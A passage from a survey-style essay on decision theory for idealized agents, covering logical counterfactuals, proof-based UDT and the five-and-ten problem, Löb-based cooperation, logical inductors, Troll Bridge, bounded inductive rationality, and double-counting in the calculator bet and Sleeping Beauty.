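A defender might answer that an agent with limited computing power doesn't yet know what its program returns, so it can consider each output without contradicting anything it has proved. This is why *Operationalizing FDT* tries to recover earlier, less informed credences. The answer explains how an agent can have credences about its output, but not which facts would change if the output were different. The proposal about shared proofs comes closer to explaining that, since it applies even to facts the agent already knows. But it measures only whether two facts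 are related, and FDT also requires knowing which one depends on the other.

Taylor had criticised logical counterfactuals before, in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). In its opening example, a robot learns its source code, believes it can take either of two actions, and takes one. When it later runs the code on the same observations, the code returns the action it took. If the robot then asks what would have happened had it taken the other action, it has to suppose either that the code would have returned something else or that it would have had different code. The second supposition avoids false mathematics but changes a fact about the robot that it normally takes as given.

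### Conditionals without intervention

Taylor's argument is about FDT's formula, and he explicitly excludes TDT, UDT and a logical version of EDT. An agent can avoid the formula's intervention by using ordinary conditional probabilities about its output. Dai's theory can be read this way. The probability that the world runs a certain way if S returns Y is then the agent's credence that it runs that way, given that S returns Y.

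Suppose a program in the twin prisoner's dilemma hasn't yet worked out its answer and has a credence of 0.4 that it will return "cooperate". Its credence that both copies will cooperate is also 0.4. The probability that the copy cooperates, given that the program returns "cooperate", is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. The calculation uses only credences the program already has and doesn't suppose anything the program knows to be false.

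This reading also deals with MacAskill's calculator example. Someone who knows how the foreign calculator works can predict its display from the ordinary one's without deciding whether the two compute the same function. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues say that an evidential theory needn't distinguish between choosing a physical act and choosing an algorithm's output, since each is evidence about the other.

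But an agent that only conditions can't tell a useful correlation from a misleading one, so it would burn the $10 in logical XOR blackmail unless it also set aside the proof. The smoking lesion raises the same issue. MacDermott and colleagues say Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but UDT seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the lesion. They prefer to class UDT with FDT as a theory of logical causation. Neither theory has a full formal definition, so the right classification is hard to settle.

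In a comment thread on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai says it is unclear what view of reality would make sense of logical counterfactuals. Updatelessness about ordinary observations fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, because the self that wins Omega's prize then exists somewhere. But that view has no place for a world in which a program returns something other than what it actually returns.

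Conditional probabilities are also limited by the division by zero described earlier. Once the program proves that it will return "defect", it assigns cooperating a probability of zero and can no longer calculate what would follow from it.

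## Reasoning by proof about one's own output

An agent could avoid this division by zero by looking for proofs of what follows from each output instead of using probabilities. Wei Dai had left this work to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced the intuition with a proof search in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010).

### Choosing by what one can prove

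Slepnev imagines two deterministic programs, a world program and an agent program. The world program runs the agent program and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". It then returns the A in the proved statement with the highest U. Agents of this kind follow proof-based UDT.

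In Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the closed box only if the agent program returns "one box". From the world's code alone, without examining its own, the agent can prove two statements:

- If I return "one box", I get $1,000,000.
- If I return "two boxes", I get $1,000.

It therefore returns "one box". Both statements are material conditionals, the "if ... then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when the "if" clause is true and the "then" clause is false. Since the agent returns only one output, one of the two statements has a false "if" clause and would be true with any amount in it. This causes no error here because the agent acts on the other statement. Returning "one box" makes that statement's "if" clause true, so the agent gets the million.

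The proof search also removes the need for a graph like FDT's. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, proving what follows from the agent's output requires locating every copy of the agent anyway. If the predictor runs a differently written program that provably gives the same output, the agent can prove this too.

Soares and Fallenstein's own version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome being considered. They apply it to a variant of the computer virus case in which the blackmailing researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if there is no attack, −100 if the agent pays and −150 if it refuses after an attack. The agent first looks for a policy that leads to 0. It finds no proof that paying does, because the researcher attacks agents that pay. But it can prove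 that refusing does, because the copy would also refuse, and the researcher would foresee this and would not attack. The agent therefore refuses without considering the other outcomes.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. An agent that chooses by proof may take the $5 bill because it has correctly proved "if I take the $10 bill, I get nothing". This conditional is true of any agent that takes the $5 bill, because the "if" clause is then false. Researchers call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual.

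The explanation of how the agent could prove such a thing before it has chosen relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement of arithmetic P, Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. So to show that P is provable, it is enough to prove that P would be true if it were provable.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the argument line by line. For each bill, the agent looks for a proof of some payoff and stops at the first one it finds. For the ten, it happens to look for a payoff of zero before any other, and it knows this about itself. Let P be the statement "the agent takes the five". Peano arithmetic can then carry out the following reasoning:

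1. If the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and the agent finds the proof of this.
2. Suppose P is provable. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, because it takes only one bill.
3. A conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is provable as well.
4. The agent finds this proof before any proof that the ten pays $10, because it looks for zero first.
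5. Comparing $5 with nothing, the agent takes the five.
6. So if P is provable, P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent takes the five. The supposition in step 2 was correct, so the proof in step 3 exists, and the agent finds it and acts on it. The agent never believes anything false. It loses $5 because the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only as a result of the choice it leads the agent to make.

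Step 4 is essential. Benson-Tilsen notes that if an agent could always assume it would find whatever proofs exist in a convenient order, the same argument would show that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument seems to rest on a confusion between "a proof exists" and "this particular search finds it". The objection is fair for informal versions, but Benson-Tilsen addresses it with an assumption about the search order.

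*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) constructs an agent that fails. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program and acts on it if it is valid. The search program looks for a proof that taking the five yields $5 and not taking it yields at most $5. If such a proof exists, the search program finds it, the agent takes the five, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so the agent verifies it and takes the five.

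Slepnev designed this search program to mislead, but he warns that one designed without that aim could do the same. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying out the $10. An ordinary proof that taking the ten pays $10 has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A search program that favours acts likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first.

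According to Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, the trouble comes from comparing acts. An agent that will accept any act it can prove yields at least $7 is safe. To take the five, it would have to prove "if I take the five, I get at least $7", and taking the five would make that statement false. But a more practical agent might have a default act and switch only if it can prove that another act is better. If its default is the ten, it could prove "if I take the ten, I get $1" and switch to the five. The statement would then be true because the agent doesn't take the ten.

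### Making one's own act unprovable

Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, suggested a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act immediately.

As long as arithmetic proves only truths, an agent with this rule can't prove that it won't take the ten, because it would then take the ten and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the agent never has to act on the rule. The rule blocks the five-and-ten argument at step 5. If P were provable, the agent would find a proof that it doesn't take the ten, and would take the ten without comparing payoffs. The rule keeps the agent from proving what it will choose before it has compared its options, much as Levi thought that deliberation crowds out prediction.

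*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) combines this rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. In Newcomb's problem, the agent proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Suppose it could also prove that one-boxing yields $42. Together these would imply that it doesn't one-box, and the rule would then make it one-box. So it can't prove the $42 payoff, and each act has exactly one provable payoff. More generally, if the agent's formal system proves that some act is best, the agent performs it.

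Without an oracle, the agent has to stop searching at some point, and Slepnev objects that nothing in the world program determines where. If the limit is too low, the agent misses genuine proofs. The limit also weakens the rule's protection, because an agent with a limited search is a program that halts, and arithmetic can prove what it does by tracing its run. The rule only ensures that any proof ruling out one of the agent's acts is too long for the agent to find.

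Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that know their search order, something like this rule is the only strategy guaranteed to find the best act. For every act, the agent must first look for a proof that the act yields the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it could then also prove that taking the ten yields that payoff, so it would take the ten.

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts with the best outcomes, so it has this protection when it evaluates its own policies. It can still misjudge simpler programs. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and the payoffs are 1 for "Low", 2 for "Medium" and 3 for "High". One can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns "Medium", and therefore that if it returned "Medium", its payoff would be 3. The algorithm may then name "Medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense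 to consider what would happen if such a program chose "High", and how complex a program must be before it counts as an agent.

Benson-Tilsen dislikes that the rule has an agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and thinks it unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. Slepnev's agent also fails when it can't prove a payoff for every act, as is often the case when the outcome is random or depends on a different program's choice.

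Even a correct proof can leave the agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent proves that the person will write 9 and writes 1, the best reply. It gets only $1 because it can predict the person so well.

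### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists. If the opponent always cooperates, the proof is easy to find and FairBot cooperates, although it could have earned more by defecting.

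Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to go first. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both do cooperate. As in the five-and-ten problem, the statement becomes true because the programs can prove it, but here the result is good for them. With a suitable version of Löb's theorem, the argument also works without an oracle, for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided that the limit is high enough.

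FairBot checks only one condition and defects by default. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a more symmetrical program. It searches all proofs in order for one showing that it should cooperate or one showing that it should defect, and acts on whichever it finds first. If neither exists, it runs forever. In an inconsistent system, its choice would depend on the search order.

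In this program, "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. "I should defect" means that a proof that the opponent defects comes before any proof that the program itself defects. The program cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects. Like FairBot, it fails to exploit a program that always cooperates. The author found the conditions by brute-force search and has no explanation of why they take this form. The software used to check the results timed out on the game between two copies, but Anthropic's AI model Claude found a lemma that let the author prove cooperation with Löb's theorem.

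### Credences about one's own output

An agent that relies on proof can't weigh risks, because that takes credences about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. The best-known way of producing such credences is a logical inductor, a procedure that keeps revising them as it finds more proofs. One can think of it as a market in contracts that each pay $1 if a certain statement is true, where the price of a contract is the credence in its statement. The traders are betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. A procedure counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any pattern of errors in the prices that an efficient program could detect, so such patterns must disappear in the long run.

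*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that this theory doesn't yet establish how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, or an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve. An agent could make decisions by using the market's prices to calculate its expected utility given each act, then choosing the act with the highest value. This has a more basic difficulty, because the prices for acts the agent doesn't take may never be tested.

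*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) describes how this can happen. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. A rich trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The market cancels each bet if the agent doesn't take that bill. The trader's bets make the ten look worthless, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bet on the five was accurate and its bet on the ten is canceled, so it can do the same the next day.

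Conditional credences are also unreliable when the act is merely very unlikely. Suppose the agent has a credence of one in a million that it will take the ten, and its credences are accurate only to within about one in a million. Its credence that it will take the ten and get $10 could then be anything from zero to one in a million. Dividing this by its credence that it will take the ten gives a conditional probability anywhere from 0 to 1, so the ten could seem to be worth anything from nothing to $10.

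More accurate credences wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupted its hardware. Given that it takes the best act, it has probably suffered damage and would pay a large sum for a reset. The best act looks bad because it would usually result from this damage.

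One attempted solution is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. It then has some chance of taking each action, and the trader who bet that the ten was worthless would lose money whenever the agent took it. But exploration shows the agent only what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts on a decision.

Suppose two copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma normally defect, but each cooperates at random 1% of the time, independently of the other. With the payoffs given earlier, a copy that cooperates gets an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A copy that defects gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Each copy therefore learns that defecting pays $1,000 more, as CDT implies. If their random cooperation always coincided, they would learn that cooperating pays $1,000,000 and defecting only $1,000. In the comments on his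 2011 post, Slepnev objected similarly to using randomness in proofs, because the copies would need correlated random choices, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

### Troll Bridge

A problem devised by Sam Eisenstat shows that an agent can reason badly even when it can't prove what it will do. In Abram Demski's telling, an agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for wading, and −10 for being blown up. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic, the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent.

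Suppose the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing yields 10. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing yields 10.
3. These two proofs together imply that I don't cross. But arithmetic can also prove that I do cross, by following my code, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
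5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent wades through the stream. This choice is defensible for an agent that requires proof, because a system like Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. Its reasoning is strange, though, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure.

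*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents the problem without the story, locates the mistake in step 2. There the agent reasons backwards from its act to what its proof search must have found, even though the search causes the act. The inference is valid, but it doesn't show what crossing would lead to. The example also undermines the idea that when two conditionals conflict, the one with the much longer proof is spurious. If the agent searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, the proof that crossing is disastrous is short, while any proof that crossing yields 10 is too long for the agent to find.

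Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion. In both, an internal fault would make the agent more likely to take a certain action and would also cause harm, and the agent avoids the action because it would be evidence of the fault. But the tickle defence doesn't help here, because there is no urge for the agent to notice, and a consistent agent can't prove that its own reasoning is sound.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane, since crossing would mean that it had proved something it shouldn't be able to prove. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen leads to checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she doesn't make the sacrifice. She ought to judge the sacrifice by what it leads to before drawing conclusions about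 the kind of player who would make it.

Demski's case against this reasoning is stronger for an agent that uses probabilities. This agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. It normally chooses the act with the higher conditional expected utility and stays off the bridge in a tie. Under its version of Nesov's rule, it also crosses if its credence that it will cross is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Crossing then can't have the higher expected utility, so if the agent crosses, it must be because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays off the bridge.

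An agent that assigned a 1% chance to being blown up would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's agent would refuse to cross even if being blown up meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would get it blown up. Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski describes an exploring agent based on a logical inductor that may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

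Nesov's rule therefore prevents the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem but allows a different kind in Troll Bridge. An agent that used causal conditionals could cross the bridge, because it could hold the troll's response and the soundness of its own reasoning fixed. But to handle cases with copies and predictors as well, it would need logical counterfactuals, which nobody has managed to define. Demski also considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, in which case agents would remain vulnerable to it.

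### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids both proofs and conditional probabilities. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then observes the reward, a number from 0 to 1. The theory doesn't specify what rewards the other options would have given.

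The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. This means the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards from these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

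In the five-and-ten problem, with payoffs rescaled to 0.5 and 1, these conditions rule out taking the five forever. One hypothesis recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be 1, and its average reward can match that estimate only if it takes the ten nearly every time. A hypothesis that predicts no reward for the ten makes no difference, because the agent has to test only hypotheses that predict a higher reward than the agent expects.

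Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice that an agent with perfect logical knowledge can't evaluate consistently. The first option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose the first option, it would prefer the second, and if it knew it would choose the second, it would prefer the first. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the hypothesis that recommends it is always right about the reward, while the second option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it.

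Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one as an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid by promising rewards, and none can bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks from round to round but adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so no hypothesis is permanently shut out of the bidding. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges.

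These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that they generally choose as EDT recommends in such cases. Two of them playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round and so has no reason to fear retaliation. But they won't necessarily cooperate, because the same theorem allows them to settle on many other patterns, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

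In the version of Troll Bridge where the troll acts only if arithmetic is inconsistent, crossing yields a reward of 10 every time, so an agent of this kind would learn to cross. It might not learn this if the troll counted testing a hypothesis as a bad reason to cross. The theory applies only to the long run and doesn't specify what an agent should do in any particular round. It also isn't updateless, because the agent judges each option by the reward it gets in rounds where it takes that option. If it played counterfactual mugging repeatedly, it would learn to refuse whenever Omega asked it to pay.

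## Treating the result of one's own calculation as evidence

Proof-based agents and logical inductors both act on what they have worked out so far. It is less clear whether an updateless agent should act on a calculated result or set it aside, as it does with other inputs.

In Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment Counterfactual Calculation, a student taking a test must say whether Q, the value of a complicated formula, is even or odd. The student initially considers both answers equally likely and types the formula into a calculator that randomly gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. It displays "even", so the student becomes 99% sure that Q is even and writes that down. Omega, the reliable predictor from counterfactual mugging, then asks the student what it should write on the test sheet in the counterfactual situation where the calculator displayed "odd".

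Imagine 100 sheets in a world where Q is even and 100 in a world where it is odd, with equal prior credence in each world:

| | Calculator displays "even" | Calculator displays "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 99 sheets | 1 sheet |
| Q is odd | 1 sheet | 99 sheets |

Omega will write the answer only on sheets in the right-hand column, and "odd" is correct on 99 of those 100. An updateless student therefore tells Omega to write "odd", despite being 99% sure that Q is even.

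The case for the opposite answer is that Q is the same number in both situations, since a random fault can change the calculator's display but not the arithmetic. If Q is probably even, it is probably even in the other situation too, and the calculator there is probably wrong.

Both arguments rest on correct counts, one of students and the other of sheets. Of the 100 students who see "even" and give Omega an instruction, 99 are in the world where Q is even, so "even" is the right instruction for nearly all of them. But those 99 students are all instructing Omega about the same sheet, while the one student in the other world is instructing it about 99 sheets. A student who updates on the display and then counts sheets has no preference between "even" and "odd", because writing "even" has a 0.99 chance of getting one sheet right and a 0.01 chance of getting 99 sheets wrong, which cancel out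 in expectation.

Several readers thought the answer depends on how Omega arrives at the other situation. If Omega just changes the display, the display there is no evidence about Q, and the student should say "even". If the calculator ran normally there and came up with "odd", its answer is evidence in the usual way.

Nesov asked whether knowledge from a display differs from knowledge people work out for themselves. Suppose the student finds that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion times, while the student in the other situation has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it displays "odd". The updateless answer is still "odd", because 90% of the sheets with that display belong to the world where Q is odd. The answer is the same even if the first student has proved that Q is even.

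This is harder to accept than the original case, because the sheets that make "odd" the better answer can exist only if the proof is wrong. But people who check a proof rely on memory and attention, which sometimes fail. One reader described the two kinds of knowledge as limiting cases of each other, since people observe the results of their own reasoning much as they observe a display.

### The calculator bet

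Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a case in which using a calculated result in the obvious way loses money. An agent has a credence of one half in a mathematical statement X. A calculator that errs at random 1% of the time reports that X is true. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. If the agent updates to a credence of 0.99, the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so the agent should apparently refuse.

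Suppose, though, that the universe is big enough to contain N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and each offered the same bet. The agent follows EDT and cares about the copies' total winnings. Copies that see the same display make the same choice. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and can win $1 each. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and can lose $1,000 each, or $10N in total.

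An agent that updates on the display, and then credits its choice with the results of every matching copy, values the bet at

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N

An agent that uses its prior credence throughout values it at

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N

The updating agent accepts the bet. It would accept even if it stood to lose $9,800, as though it were 99.99% sure of X, even though its calculator is wrong one time in a hundred. The agent that uses its prior accepts only if the possible loss is below $99, the limit that a credence of 0.99 ordinarily justifies. It values the bet at −$9.01 multiplied by N/2, the number of copies it expected to see "true".

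The updating agent double counts by using the same evidence once to revise its credences and again when counting the agents whose choices match its own. The calculator's display raises the agent's odds on X from 1:1 to 99:1. Then, because calculators are usually right, the agent finds 99 times as many matching copies if X is true as if X is false, which multiplies the odds by 99 again.

Christiano gives up updating rather than counting, because he thinks an EDT agent that cares about all its copies, and whose choice is evidence of theirs, has to add up their results. In his view, the standard arguments for updating show how an agent should bet, but not that it should calculate expected utility with revised credences. An agent that calculates with its prior already bets at the odds a Bayesian would recommend, as Dai's program did with the coloured balls. Christiano therefore sees updating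 as a description of what the EDT calculation does, not an input to it. He similarly considers causation a useful way to describe good decisions, but not something EDT needs to be given.

On this view, an EDT agent can't choose whether to be updateless, but whom it cares about remains open. Suppose someone splits into two people, A and B, who will live separate lives. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. B has a button too, but it does nothing. Before either knows which one they are, both want to press. Once A learns that they are A, pressing makes sense only if A still cares about B. Christiano suspects that disputes about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes are really about whether to care about other versions of oneself in this way, though he is less sure of this than of the point about updating.

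### Objections to the diagnosis

The number of copies that bet along with the agent is a consequence of its choice. One reader thought the agent should therefore take the bet, but this consequence doesn't justify the first update. If agents in this position always accept, they lose an average of $4.5N in total.

The same reader made a more useful point about the case where every copy bets if the agent does, each on whatever its own calculator displays. Then 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N whether X is true or false, so updating on the display can't distort the total. Another reader concluded that the whole problem comes from ignoring the copies that saw "false". That explanation works if those copies get an equivalent bet on "false", but someone could offer a bet only to the copies that saw "true".

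A different objection was that the agent isn't following EDT, because its utility depends on people in other possible worlds, not just on the actual outcome. But the copies in the calculator bet all live in one very large universe, for example on different planets, so a single outcome can include all of them.

Someone also asked why Christiano blamed EDT in particular, since any theory that credits a choice with the results of other agents' choices seems to have the same problem. *Operationalizing FDT* says that FDT does double count by default.

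Programs that learn by trial and error could fall into the same pattern without calculating anything about copies. Suppose many identical learning programs face the calculator bet repeatedly, and each program's reward is the total that all of them win. In each round, the bet is offered either to those that saw "true" or to those that saw "false", never both. A program that accepts is usually in a large group that wins and rarely in a small group that loses. Its average reward for accepting is therefore positive, so it learns to bet, even though the programs lose money overall.

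### When the evidence is a proof

A reply to Christiano's argument gives a case where double counting happens even with proofs that are never wrong. An agent therefore can't always avoid the problem by ignoring the displays of unreliable instruments while still updating on what it proves.

Let Y1 and Y2 be independent mathematical statements, each with a credence of one half, and let X be the statement that both are true. X then has a prior credence of one quarter. Of N copies of the agent, half try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Each succeeds if its statement is true, and none has time to try the other statement. Afterwards, each copy that succeeded may bet on X.

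| | Copies that succeed | Result of betting on X |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | N | All of them win |
| Only Y1 true | N/2 | All of them lose |
| Only Y2 true | N/2 | All of them lose |
| Neither true | 0 | No one bets |

An agent that has proved Y1 raises its credence in X to one half. If it also counts every copy that succeeded, it finds N winners if X is true and N/2 losers if X is false, so it will risk up to $2 to win $1. Under the prior, there is a 0.25 chance of N winners and a 0.5 chance of N/2 losers, so the agent should risk no more than $1 to win $1. If all the copies bet $2 to win $1, their average total is 0.25 × $1 × N − 0.5 × $2 × N/2 = −$0.25N.

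A bookmaker can exploit this with two bets that together can lose the agent money but never make it any. Before the agent tries to prove its statement, he offers a bet that costs it $1 if X is true and pays it $1.10 if its statement is true but X is false. This is worth 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.025 per copy, so the agent accepts. If it finds a proof, he offers a second bet that pays it $0.70 if X is true and costs it $1.20 if X is false. After updating and counting, the agent values this at 0.5 × $0.70 × N − 0.5 × $1.20 × N/2 = $0.05N, so it accepts. Over both bets, it loses $0.30 if X is true and $0.10 if only its own statement is true. If its statement is false, no money changes hands.

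Unlike the calculator bet, the example works only if an agent that has proved Y1 regards its choice as evidence of what the copies that proved Y2 will do. If it counts only the copies that proved Y1, there are N/2 of them whether or not X is true, and it bets correctly. The person who proposed the example therefore thought the argument against updating on proofs was weaker than the argument against updating on observations. The situation in the example also seems less common than having an unreliable source of information about mathematics.

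Another reader doubted that mathematics was relevant. The numbers would be the same if Y1 and Y2 were claims about two physical constants and each copy had time for one decisive experiment.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers had already found the same error in Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" say that her credence in heads should still be one half, because she has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" say that it should be one third, because heads accounts for only one of the three possible wakings.

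Suppose that at every waking Beauty may take a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses some amount if it landed heads. She is sure that she will choose the same way at each waking. The largest loss she will risk depends both on her credence and on whether she credits her choice with one bet or with two:

| | Credits only the present bet (CDT) | Credits the bets at both wakings (EDT) |
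|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $1 | $2 |
| Thirder | $2 | $4 |

Someone who always accepts wins twice after tails and loses once after heads, so the break-even point is $2. A thirder who follows EDT calculates it as $4 because she counts the second waking twice, once when she raises her credence in tails to two thirds and again when she doubles her winnings after tails.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, constructs bets on which the mistake guarantees a loss. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she may take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An EDT thirder counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values this second bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0 and accepts it if offered a tiny bonus. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin landed.

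The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had earlier constructed a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, whose betting odds are too cautious about tails. Briggs proves that the other two combinations, thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT, are safe from Dutch books of this kind. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, and that accepting a bet isn't evidence about the coin.

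Thirding is an instance of the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which an agent should weight each possibility by its prior probability times the number of observers in it who are in the agent's situation. Heads and tails start out equally likely, but tails contains two wakings like Beauty's present one, so it gets twice the weight.

EDT and SIA are an especially bad combination for an agent that can create observers. Suppose an agent wants to maximise what a charity receives. It can donate $10 now, or it can buy a $10 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, which it would then donate. The ticket is worth $1 on average. The agent can also copy itself, and it considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, creating 1,000 copies with exactly its present experiences. Under SIA, winning then has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing has a weight of 0.99, so the agent's credence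 that it will win is 0.91. It therefore expects to donate $91 if it follows this plan, so it buys the ticket.

### Trouble for the combinations that work

Both combinations that Briggs defends fail in more complicated cases. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) describes two Beauties who share a bank account. With probability 1/4 there is only a white room, with probability 1/4 only a black room, and with probability 1/2 both. One Beauty wakes in the white room if it exists, and the other wakes in the black room if it exists.

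A Beauty who wakes in the white room learns that this room exists, so her credence that both rooms exist rises to 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this because she wakes only once. She also assumes that the other Beauty would make the same choice, since their situations mirror each other. She will therefore risk up to $4 to win $1 on a bet that there are two rooms, even though the break-even point is $2.

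Here is one way to exploit her. On Sunday, the pair accept a bet that loses $2.50 if both rooms exist and wins $2.60 if only one does. On waking, each Beauty accepts a bet that wins $1 if both rooms exist and loses $3 if only one does. Overall, they lose 50 cents if both rooms exist and 40 cents if only one does.

The structure is almost the same as in the case of Y1 and Y2, with waking in the white room in place of proving Y1. The example shows that halfing differs from being updateless, because a halfer doesn't revise her credences on learning that she is awake but does on learning the colour of her room. An EDT agent that kept its Sunday credences would stop at $2.

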